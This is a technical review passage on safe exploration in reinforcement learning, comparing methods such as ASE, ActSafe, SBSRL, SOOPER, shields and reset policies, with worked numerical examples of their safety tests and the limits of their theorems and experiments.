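Both worlds have only one dimension. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states. The robot has to explore the whole boundary of the safe set, because the method doesn't extrapolate beyond what the constants allow.

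### Practising on the lower rope

In most real settings, an action doesn't have the same result every time. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) allows for this randomness and relies on a different kind of prior knowledge. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. A step changes his position in the same way on both ropes, so what he learns on the low rope also applies to the high one.

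The designer supplies this knowledge in two parts. An analogy function $\alpha$ matches each result on one rope with the corresponding result on the other. A distance $\Delta$ limits how much the probabilities of matching results can differ between the two state-action pairs $(s,a)$ and $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$:

$$\sum_{s'}\left|P(s'\mid s,a)-P(\alpha(s')\mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\right|\le\Delta.$$

For identical ropes $\Delta$ is 0. If there is more wind between the towers, it has to be larger.

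The ASE algorithm is given a list of immediately dangerous actions at the start, but it has to learn which actions lead to danger later. A walker who loses his balance is still unhurt, but he may have no action left that prevents a fall. ASE therefore allows an action only if every possible result leaves a way back to the safe set.

Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible result has at least a known minimum probability $\tau$, so that they can compile a complete list of results from a limited number of trials. If $\tau$ is 0.05, the chance that 100 trials all miss a given result is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. Without such a minimum, no number of trials could rule out a one-in-a-million fall.

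They also assume that, for each safe action at the edge of the safe set, every step of some return path has an analogue inside the set, at a distance of at most $\tau/4$. The walker must therefore be able to practise turning round and walking back, as well as crossing. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but without it the system might be unable to enlarge its safe set and have to keep a poor policy forever.

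The theorem gives two guarantees, and the probability that both hold is at least $1-\delta$. The first is that ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The second is a limit on the number of steps at which its policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best safe policy. This limit grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the other quantities in the problem.

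ASE also avoids exploring the whole safe set. It plans the route it would take to its goal if everything uncertain turned out well, then tries only the safe actions that help determine whether that route is safe.

Roderick and colleagues ran ASE in two simulated worlds: a grid with five islands, and a platform game in which a badly chosen jump can make a later fall unavoidable. ASE never entered an unsafe state, while three methods that used the same analogies but had no safety rule did so many times. The table gives the average numbers. MBIE is an optimistic method that explores along promising routes.

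| Method | Grid with islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

Versions of R-max and epsilon-greedy restricted to the safe set also stayed safe, but they took far more poor actions than ASE before settling on a good policy. The designer can make sure the analogies are right in a simulation, but on a physical machine a wrong analogy would do the same harm as a wrong entry in SafeMDP's function $f$.

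### Clearing policies instead of states

A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a method can't check its states one by one. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and two colleagues, 2017) was an early answer for such systems. It defines safety by Lyapunov stability, which relies on a function of the state that falls as the system moves, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. As long as the function keeps falling, the system is returning to its resting point. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) credits this algorithm with strong theoretical guarantees. It objects that the algorithm needs a simulator that can generate transitions on demand, and so doesn't suit a system that has to learn online from its own experience.

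Their own algorithm, also called ActSafe, works in episodes. In each episode the system follows one policy for $T$ steps and records what happens. It moves according to

$$s_{t+1}=f^*(s_t,a_t)+w_t,$$

where $f^*$ is unknown and $w_t$ is random noise. Safety is a cost budget: the expected total cost of each episode must not exceed $d$.

ActSafe fits a Gaussian process to the recorded moves. The model predicts the next state, rather than a safety measure as in SafeMDP, and gives an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each prediction. Every function that stays within the model's error bounds plausibly describes how the system moves, and each predicts a different cost for a given policy.

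ActSafe is pessimistic about safety and assumes the highest of these costs, $P_n(\pi)$. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set $S_n$ if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d,$$

where $D$ bounds how much the costs of the two policies can differ, given how differently they act. This is SafeMDP's test with policies in place of states. With a budget of 10, a known policy whose worst-case cost is 7 can clear a new one at a distance of 2 but not one at a distance of 4. Once more data have lowered the worst-case cost to 5, it can clear that one too.

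When it decides what to try, ActSafe is optimistic. With $\mathcal M_n$ for the set of plausible models, it follows the policy

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in S_n}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\big\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\big\|\Big].$$

ActSafe looks for the safe policy that could take the system through the most uncertain situations, and it judges each policy by the most favorable plausible model. Too much optimism about exploration only wastes an episode, but underestimating the danger could wreck the system, so ActSafe assumes the worst about safety. After a fixed number of these episodes, it starts to pursue the reward.

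The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs stays within the budget. After enough episodes, its policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could have proved safe step by step from the seed. As with SafeMDP, the guarantee requires the error bounds to contain the true values. The number of episodes needed is again impractically large. It grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

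The distance $D$ is also very loose. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and each step costs at most 1, so the total cost cannot exceed 100. If a new policy can shift each next state by just 1 per cent of the noise's standard deviation, $D$ is already 100 or more. In practice, As and colleagues drop this test, which is hard to compute, and instead require that a policy's own worst-case cost stay within the budget.

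In its first experiments, ActSafe used Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart, and explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that relied on the model's mean prediction and OPAX, an exploration algorithm without safety constraints, both incurred costs. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. In ten runs of each task, ActSafe broke the constraint much less than three earlier algorithms and earned slightly less reward than the best of them, LAMBDA. In harder versions, where rewards were rare, it learned far more than a greedy explorer and went over the budget once in the three tasks.

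These figures exclude a warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which every algorithm collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues explain that safety is impractical with untrained networks, and compare the warm-up to a first phase under supervision. The warm-up supplied less than 5 per cent of the data, but on a physical robot somebody would have to prevent accidents throughout those steps.

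### A finite sample in place of the worst case

ActSafe's proof needs the highest cost over infinitely many plausible models. In general nobody can compute this exactly, so the practical version uses approximations that the proof doesn't cover. Vignola and colleagues replace the infinite set with a finite sample. Before learning starts, their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from the Gaussian process. Each is a complete guess at how the system moves. With $J_c(\pi,f)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ if the system moves according to $f$, the system may follow a policy only if

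$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M.$$

The safety proof works if at least one sampled model is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true model everywhere. The sample almost certainly won't include the worst plausible model, but it doesn't have to, because the system follows only the true one. Expected costs under the true model and the close sampled model differ by at most $\Delta_\zeta$, so a policy with an expected cost of at most $d-\Delta_\zeta$ under the close model has an expected cost of at most $d$ in reality. Nobody knows which sampled model is the close one, so the policy has to stay within $d-\Delta_\zeta$ under all of them.

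If a single guess is close enough with probability $p$, then $M$ independent guesses all miss with probability $(1-p)^M$. To keep this below $\delta$, the algorithm needs

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)},\qquad p=\exp\left(-d_x\left(\tfrac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\right)\right).$$

This $p$ is a lower bound on the true probability. Here $d_x$ is the number of dimensions of the state, and $B$ limits the size and irregularity of the difference between the true function and the system's initial model. The term $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, since a closer match is less likely.

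If the inner bracket is 5, then with one dimension $p$ is about 0.7 per cent, and about 440 guesses are enough for 95 per cent confidence. The same confidence takes about 1.5 billion guesses with four dimensions.

The safety margin makes matters worse. It is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 100 steps, four dimensions, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the margin is 200,000 times $\zeta$. To keep it down to one unit of cost, a guess would have to match the truth to within five millionths everywhere. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large and report that far fewer guesses suffice in practice. Their experiments with Gaussian processes used 30.

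The argument therefore requires a known, correct bound $B$ and Gaussian noise. It also requires a safe seed, which is a policy that stays within the budget, with room to spare, under every function that the initial error bounds allow. The initial model may come from a simulator or recorded data, as long as somebody can bound its error.

After each episode, SBSRL moves any part of a guess that lies outside the new error bounds to the nearest bound. If the truth lies within the bounds, this can only bring the guess closer to it. As the guesses come to agree, policies that an implausible guess had blocked begin to pass.

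SBSRL explores while pursuing reward, without a separate exploration phase. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the safety test and are expected to yield at least a set amount of new information. If the safe policy with the highest predicted reward is already informative enough, the information requirement doesn't change the choice. When no safe policy meets the requirement any more, the system stops exploring.

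With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy SBSRL runs stays within the budget, exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, and the final policy is nearly the best that gradual changes can reach from the seed without passing through an unsafe policy. This probability applies to all episodes jointly but, as with any cost budget, a single run may still exceed the limit.

In the same pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode of five runs and reached nearly optimal rewards. A version that tested policies only against the mean prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration. These results support the idea more than the theorem, because the main experiments drew new random values at every step instead of keeping each guess fixed, which the proof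 doesn't cover. Vignola and colleagues also tested the version with fixed guesses, which the proof does cover, and it stayed within the budget too.

They also tested the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The controller made 60 decisions a second and had to handle delays in the motors and tracking cameras. It started with a model and a policy trained on recorded drives, and used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions. In three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within this limit throughout training, while a version that used only the mean estimate of the energy loss lost more energy during training. The result is encouraging, but three runs are too few to show how rare failures are.

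### Learning whether a reset is possible

ActSafe and SBSRL limit unsafe behavior during an episode, but neither requires the system to finish near its starting point. Both assume that the next episode begins back at the start, whereas SafeMDP had to prove that the system could return. Vignola and colleagues concede that their approach effectively needs manual resets, which are difficult to arrange in practice.

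The method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues also learns when the system can reset. The system moves continuously under random disturbances, like a drone in gusty wind. A few numbers $\theta$ describe each control it can try, such as the directions in which to fly. For each control and each time $t$, the method estimates the probability $s(\theta,t)$ that the system is inside the safe region and the probability $r(\theta,t)$ that it is in a state from which it can reset. Their example is a chemical reactor, which can often restart only early in a batch, before irreversible reactions occur.

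The system runs the same control many times and records where it is at the chosen time. The method uses these positions to estimate the probabilities of safety and reset. It then uses the results for all controls tried so far to predict these probabilities for similar controls, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each prediction to get a pessimistic estimate. A control passes if the pessimistic safety estimate is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every moment up to the end of the run, and the pessimistic reset estimate is at least $1-\xi$ at the end. The system next tries the passing control with the greatest uncertainty.

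The theorem shows that, with high probability, every control the system tries meets both thresholds. Exploration ends after a finite number of rounds, and the estimates are then accurate for all the controls that pass. The proof requires that the probabilities change smoothly with the control, the time and the state, and that the designer knows one safe control that ends in the reset region. The theorem doesn't establish how many controls will eventually pass.

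The number of repetitions is a serious obstacle for a physical machine. If a sufficiently smooth system tries $N$ controls, the theorem requires up to about $N^3$ runs of each. Ignoring constant factors, 100 controls could take a million runs each.

The safety threshold also applies to each moment separately, so meeting it does not mean that most runs stay safe throughout. Suppose that a different tenth of the runs leaves the safe region at each of ten moments. Nine runs in ten are inside at any one time, so the safety level is 0.9, but every run leaves the region once.

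Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a square area with strong disturbances in one part. The vehicle had to stay inside the square and finish within 2.5 units of the centre, where it started. They plotted the safety and reset levels over 1,000 rounds for several thresholds. Stricter thresholds confined the vehicle to fewer controls, so the model learned much less about the other controls. With a permitted failure probability of 0.1, the model's predictions of the safety level had a mean squared error of 0.70, or a typical error of more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without thresholds, the mean squared error was 0.002.

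The paper leaves tests on physical machines and comparisons with other methods to future work. In its simulation, a controller written in advance handled the hardest part, steering the vehicle back towards the centre after six units of time. The method therefore had to learn only how likely this controller was to succeed.

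## Exploring freely until a trusted fallback takes over

In Brogat-Motte and colleagues' simulation, a prewritten controller steered the vehicle back towards the centre at the end of each run. Some researchers build the whole permission rule around such a fallback policy. If the fallback works and takes over in time, nobody has to understand the learning policy that the system otherwise follows or prove anything about it, so that policy can be a neural network that changes after every episode.

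Engineers often have a suitable fallback already, such as an autopilot that can hover a helicopter but can't do much else. The fallback doesn't need to perform well, because the system uses it only when the learning policy's next action looks too risky.

### Checking the way out before each action

Most of these methods repeat the same check at every step. The system predicts where the proposed action would lead and determines whether the fallback could still keep it within the limits from there. If so, it executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback's action or, in some methods, the nearest action that passes the check.

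Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops it in 10 m. It makes ten decisions a second. At 11.5 m from the wall, the learning policy proposes to keep going. That would bring the robot to 10.5 m, where it could still stop, so the action is allowed. At 10.5 m the policy proposes the same action, but that would bring the robot to 9.5 m, too close to stop. The fallback takes over instead, and the robot stops half a metre from the wall. The check works the same way whether the learning policy plans its actions well or picks them at random.

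On a wet floor the brakes might provide only 4.5 m/s². The robot would then need 11.1 m to stop and would hit the wall at a little over 2 m/s. The check therefore has to assume the weakest braking that the system can't rule out. If that is 4 m/s², the robot needs 12.5 m to stop and should have braked earlier.

The system still has to predict what the next action will do and what the fallback can achieve afterwards. It doesn't need to predict the rest of the learning policy's plan, because it checks again before each action. But a fallback doesn't make the first use of a gripper any safer, because a robot that can't bound the gripper's effects can't tell whether the fallback will still work.

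### From baseline controllers to safety filters

In 2008, Hans, Schneegass and colleagues combined a measure of how safe a state is with a backup policy that leads the system out of critical states. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) starts from a baseline policy that is safe but mediocre. Its algorithm, PI-SRL, first imitates the baseline and stores example states and the action it took in each. It then adds small random changes to these actions to look for improvements.

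PI-SRL treats a state as known if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored one. Suppose two numbers describe each state, the only stored state is (0, 0), and $\theta$ is 0.5. Then (0.3, 0.3) is known, at a distance of 0.42, and (0.4, 0.4) is unknown, at 0.57. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over and returns the system to a known one. García and Fernández applied the method to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business.

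This check comes after the action, when the helicopter is already in the unfamiliar state. The helicopter's safety therefore depends on keeping the random changes small and on a baseline that can recover from just outside the known region. García and Fernández openly accept that larger changes lead to more new behaviour but make damage more likely.

Shielding checks an agent's actions before it takes them. A designer writes a safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters the water", and supplies a model of the surroundings. A program then computes which actions to forbid. *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, by Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), distinguishes post-shields, which replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, from pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions before it chooses.

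When the model involves chance, the shield works with probabilities. Let $v(s,a)$ be the highest probability of staying safe for a set number of steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$, if the system then acts as safely as it can. The safest policy in the model thus serves as the fallback. The shield blocks $a$ if

$$v(s,a)<\lambda\max_{a'}v(s,a').$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the safest action is 99 per cent safe, the cut-off is 89.1 per cent, so an action that is 95 per cent safe passes and one that is 85 per cent safe doesn't. If the safest action is only 50 per cent safe, the cut-off falls to 45 per cent. The relative threshold always leaves the system at least one action, but it also allows very risky actions when even the safest one is risky.

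If nothing in the environment is random, a shield can guarantee that the system never breaks the requirement, provided that the model is complete and accurate. Tappler and colleagues note that such a model rarely exists, so they learn one from the agent's exploration. Their first shield allows every action, so an agent on a slippery grid has accidents before the learned model is good enough for a shield to prevent them. Later shields prevent many accidents. The method can make training in simulation more efficient, but it doesn't protect a physical machine on its first attempt.

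Control engineers arrived at similar safety filters through reachability analysis. They compute the set of states from which some control can keep the system within its limits despite any disturbance up to a known size. The filter lets the learning policy act freely inside this set and intervenes at its edge.

*Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a related filter, the Generalized Action Governor, which also tries to change the proposed action as little as possible. It accepts only actions that satisfy the limits now and lead into a safe set under every possible disturbance, and it picks the one closest to the proposal. If a policy proposes to steer by 20 degrees and only angles up to 12 degrees pass, the governor steers by 12. If no action passes, a backup controller takes over.

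From any state in the safe set, the backup controller must keep the system within its limits forever and eventually return it to the set. The system may leave the set on the way, which makes a suitable set easier to find. Fang and colleagues prove that if the first action passes, the system is certain never to break a limit, whatever policy proposes the actions. This guarantee requires a model of how the system moves and a correct bound on the disturbances.

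### A budget that always covers the way out

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, applies the idea when the system doesn't know exactly how it moves. The fallback $\hat\pi$ is a conservative policy that comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Each episode has a cost budget $d$. At step $t$, the system may execute the learning policy's action $a_t$ only if

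$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost the system has already incurred in this episode. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the system takes action $a_t$ and then follows the fallback.

Suppose the budget is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the system has incurred a cost of 3 by step 2. If the estimate for the proposed action is 8, the total is 3 + 0.81 × 8 = 9.48, so the system executes the action. If the estimate is 9, the total is 10.29, so the fallback takes over and stays in control for the rest of the episode, even if the learning policy later proposes actions that would fit the budget.

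The safety proof goes step by step. It requires that the fallback be able to stay within the budget from the start of the episode. An action passes the test only if it leaves enough of the budget to switch to the fallback afterwards. If the next action fails the test, the fallback takes over, and the expected total stays within what the previous test allowed. The proof also requires the fallback to finish the episode, because the estimate assumes that it does.

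Ideally, $Q$ would be the highest cost under any plausible model, as in ActSafe's proof. To make it computable, SOOPER instead predicts with its average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big],$$

where $s_0=s$, $a_0=a$, and all later actions come from the fallback. The model's uncertainty after $n$ episodes is $\sigma_n$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

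As the system gathers data, the penalty shrinks and more actions pass. Suppose the estimate of 9 in the example consists of 6 for expected costs and 3 for uncertainty. If later episodes halve the uncertainty, the estimate falls to 7.5 and the total to about 9.08, so the same action now passes.

This guarantee limits the average cost, so it doesn't prevent every violation. The estimate of 8 might be an average of two equally likely outcomes with costs of 2 and 14, which would make the totals 4.62 and 14.34. The action passes because their average is 9.48, even though half of such runs exceed the budget.

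Discounting further weakens the guarantee for late accidents. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a crash with a cost of 100 adds only about 0.5 to the total if it happens at step 50. A designer also can't demand perfect safety by setting the budget to zero, because costs are never negative, so no action could pass the test and the fallback would control every episode. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states for future work.

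### Learning not to need the fallback

A policy that ignored the safety check could keep proposing the same forbidden shortcut. The fallback would step in every time, and the system would stay safe without improving. SOOPER avoids this by training the learning policy in a simulation built from the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as an action fails the safety check. The policy then receives one last reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point.

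Suppose a car has to reach a goal behind some tyres. The fallback takes a wide detour worth 20 points, a tighter route that passes the safety test is worth 35, and driving straight through the tyres would be worth 50. If the simulation ignored the test, the policy would learn to drive through the tyres. In SOOPER's simulation, an attempt to do so ends when the test fails and earns about as much as the detour, so the tighter route is the best option. The policy therefore learns to avoid the fallback wherever it can safely do better.

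This also lets SOOPER use ordinary reinforcement learning methods, because the simulated problem has no separate safety constraint. The policy may drive into the simulated tyres any number of times, since the safety test still applies to every action in the real world.

Wendl and colleagues tested the effect of the early endings by removing them. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated race car, costs stayed high without the early endings. With them, costs fell, and the system needed the fallback less often as training went on.

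The learning policy also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which encourages it to collect data that might clear more actions as safe while it still pursues the task. ActSafe, by contrast, spends its first episodes only on exploration and may perform badly during them.

### The safety and regret theorems

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. It makes four main assumptions:

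- The random disturbances are Gaussian, with a known spread.
- The designer knows how quickly the next state, the reward and the cost can change as the state and action change, and how irregular the system's motion can be.
- The model is calibrated, so its error bounds contain the true motion.
- The fallback stays within the budget from the start under every model that the initial knowledge allows.

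The theorem also prescribes a very heavy penalty for uncertainty:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $d_s$ is the number of dimensions of the state, $\beta$ sets the width of the model's error bounds, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of a single step. With four dimensions, $\gamma$ at 0.9, $\beta$ at 2, noise of 0.1 and $\bar C$ at 1, the weight is 540. If the model's uncertainty were 0.01 at every step, the penalty alone would add 54 to the estimate and use up a budget of 10 several times over. In the experiments, the researchers treated the weight as a setting to tune. On the pole task, higher values made violations less likely and lower values gave better performance.

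The second theorem concerns regret, the total reward that the system gives up during learning because it doesn't yet follow the best safe policy. With $J_r(\pi^*)$ for the expected reward of that policy and $J_r(\bar\pi_n)$ for what the system earns in episode $n$, fallback included, the theorem states

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big)\le \mathcal O\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\right).$$

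The factor $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can still reveal about the system's motion. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would raise the bound on the total loss only tenfold, so the average loss per episode would shrink towards zero. But $\Gamma$ grows with the number of episodes $N$, and doubling $\Gamma$ multiplies the bound by about 11. The average loss provably shrinks towards zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of $N$, which requires the system to move in a fairly smooth and predictable way.

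SOOPER's regret bound covers performance during learning, whereas the earlier guarantees for ActSafe and SAILR concern only the final policy. But the bound doesn't show that learning is fast. The proof requires the fallback to vary its actions at random, so that its data provide some information about actions the best policy might take. For a car with two controls that each range from −1 to 1, and random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, this step alone introduces a factor of almost 9 million into the bound. Less variation makes the factor larger.

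The regret theorem also assumes that the fallback incurs no more cost than the best safe policy from any state. Otherwise, SOOPER can find only the best policy that always leaves enough budget to switch to this fallback, which may be worse than the best safe policy. If the robot facing the wall has weak brakes, for example, it may never learn to drive fast near walls, even if it could learn to steer round them safely.

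### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The main experiments used five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback under slightly altered physics, such as a different pole length or weaker motors, then let the system continue learning under the true physics. They compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that did so.

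These costs are averages over batches of 128 runs, so they support the guarantee as the theorem states it but don't show how bad the worst single run was. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when its only input was small greyscale camera images, and when its fallback came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

Another experiment tested disturbances that the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to controls that range from −1 to 1, although the fallback had been trained without them. SOOPER stayed within its budget on every task, which suggests that a sufficiently conservative fallback matters more than the exact form of the noise.

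In the hardware test, a small race car had to drive to a goal behind tyres, much as in Vignola and colleagues' test. The fallback came from a simulator. In five runs, the car stayed within its budget on average throughout training and ended with about twice the fallback's reward. In a second test, the fallback came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the budget.

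Contact with a tyre was again scored by the car's kinetic energy, which is a sensible measure of damage for a toy-sized car but allows gentle bumps. Like ActSafe and SBSRL, SOOPER needs a reset after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem.

### Emergency stops and interventions that should fade

SOOPER's budget is weaker than the guarantee of MASE, an algorithm that Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) describe in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. MASE aims to keep every state safe with high probability by giving the system an extra action, an emergency stop. When no other action looks safe, the system stops, and the action that brought it there receives a large penalty, so the policy learns to avoid such situations.

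Early in training, when the model is still very uncertain, the system often stops even though it has safe actions left. These unnecessary stops become rarer as the estimates improve.

A slow warehouse robot can make an emergency stop by cutting its motors, but a drone that cuts its motors will fall. Wendl and colleagues call it restrictive to assume an emergency stop is available, because the stop has to work in any state, as if the system could stop time. A SOOPER fallback only needs to keep the expected cost within the budget from the states the rule lets the system enter, but someone still has to supply such a fallback.

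SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), is closer to SOOPER. It compares a proposed action with what a backup policy would do and lets the backup take over if the action looks too dangerous. It trains the learning policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method on a modified problem in which an intervention ends the episode.

SAILR's performance guarantee depends on how often the best policy would trigger an intervention. If the best route to a goal passes through a narrow gap and the rule triggers an intervention whenever the robot approaches, the robot may settle for a much longer route and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee leads to the best policy only if such interventions become rare. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR gives no formal conditions under which this happens.

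SOOPER's proof gives such conditions. If the best policy always leaves some margin in the budget, even counting the cost of a switch to the fallback, the rule can stop it only when the effect of uncertainty exceeds that margin. This becomes less likely as the model improves. The proof depends on a long list of assumptions about the model, the noise and the fallback.

The two methods also differ in what the robot can learn from the backup. In one experiment, a robot that had learned to find a large goal had to find a goal half the size. With a simple braking routine as the backup, as in SAILR, the robot stayed within its budget but learned more slowly than with SOOPER, whose backup could also approach a goal. Versions that learned the task from scratch failed to master it in 200 episodes.

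### Learning to stay upright before learning to explore

A machine that has to keep moving to stay safe can't use braking as its fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a four-legged robot a recovery policy that takes over when the learning policy is about to break a safety limit and hands control back once it predicts no further violation. The learning policy can therefore resume after a near-fall, whereas in SOOPER the fallback would finish the episode.

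Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train such a safety policy before goal-directed exploration begins. They compare this to a hiker who can walk on unfamiliar ground because keeping one's balance works much the same everywhere. They first train the safety policy in simulation, where it can start from any situation and fail without damage. They then freeze it and train a second policy to reach many different goals, with the safety policy ready to take over.

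To decide when to switch, the method uses two estimates. One reflects how many steps the safety policy needs to return the system to a comfortable state, such as a drone hovering level. The other reflects how close the system will come to failure on the way.

The number of steps to recovery can mislead on its own because it jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible. Neural networks tend to smooth over such jumps, so the network may still predict a quick recovery just past that point. The second estimate uses a safety measure that changes smoothly and rises above zero only when the system fails.

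The method uses the worst value of this measure along the path, because a sum can hide a failure. If the values on a path are −1, −1 and 0.5, their sum is −1.5, which looks safe even though the last value indicates a crash. The method also predicts a range of possible outcomes and bases its decision on the worst part of that range, such as the worst 10 per cent.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pole on a cart and a simulated drone. They chose these systems because neither has an emergency stop. Doing nothing leads to a fall or a crash, and in some states no action can prevent one. They report that the systems reached a large part of the possible goals with very few mistakes, far fewer than with ordinary goal-directed learning.

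They offer no theorem and explain that one would require strong assumptions and a nearly perfect safety policy. Their approach relies on the system responding to its controls in much the same way everywhere. A drone that practised only in still air might not recover from gusts around a tall building. It might also switch to the fallback too late, because the estimates that trigger the switch come from the same practice.

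## Exploring only what can be undone

A fallback has to take over before damage happens, so the system must predict each action's effects well enough to switch in time. A system that can reverse whatever a trial does doesn't need that prediction. It can try an action, look at the result, and undo the action if the result is bad. For example, an engineer who doesn't know what a setting does can copy the configuration file, change the setting, and restore the copy if the service stops responding.

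In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, an action is uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes all its effects whatever the state was before. With $a[s]$ for the state that follows from action $a$ in state $s$, and $S$ for the states under consideration, that sequence $\pi$ has to satisfy

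$$\pi[a[s]]=s\quad\text{for every } s\in S \text{ in which } a \text{ is possible.}$$

Renaming a file from "draft" to "final" is uniformly reversible, because renaming it back always works. Overwriting the file isn't, because undoing it means writing back the old contents, which differ each time. But a system that saves a copy first can restore the file without knowing what the action did to it.

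A saved copy lets a system try actions it knows nothing about, provided they change nothing outside the copy. SafeMDP would forbid such a trial, and a fallback couldn't make it safe. But a robot can't restore a shelf of glasses from a saved copy, so it has to learn which actions undo the effects of others.

### Learning the way back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies side by side. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to return the robot to its starting conditions. While the reset policy practises, it also learns an estimate $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ of how well a reset would go after action $a$ in state $s$. The robot may execute an action of the forward policy only if

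$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}.$$

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. With the threshold $Q_{\min}$ at 0.4, an action that leaves a 30 per cent chance of getting back fails the test, and the reset policy takes control before the robot executes it. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass. The only forecast the method relies on is whether the robot can get back.

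The estimate can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several estimates and let the designer choose how cautious the robot should be. A pessimistic robot stops if any estimate is below the threshold, and an optimistic one stops only if all of them are.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training. A simulated arm that could knock a puck out of reach needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. For a simulated running robot near a cliff, the method cut manual resets to about a tenth and led to a much higher final reward, because the robot wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

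Some manual resets were still needed. Early in training, the reset policy may not yet recognise a dangerous state, and a physical robot could go over the cliff while it learns. The reset also restores only what the designer's reward measures. In the walking tasks, the reset policy earned a high reward when the robot stood upright, so a robot that got up again would count as reset even if it had knocked over a vase.

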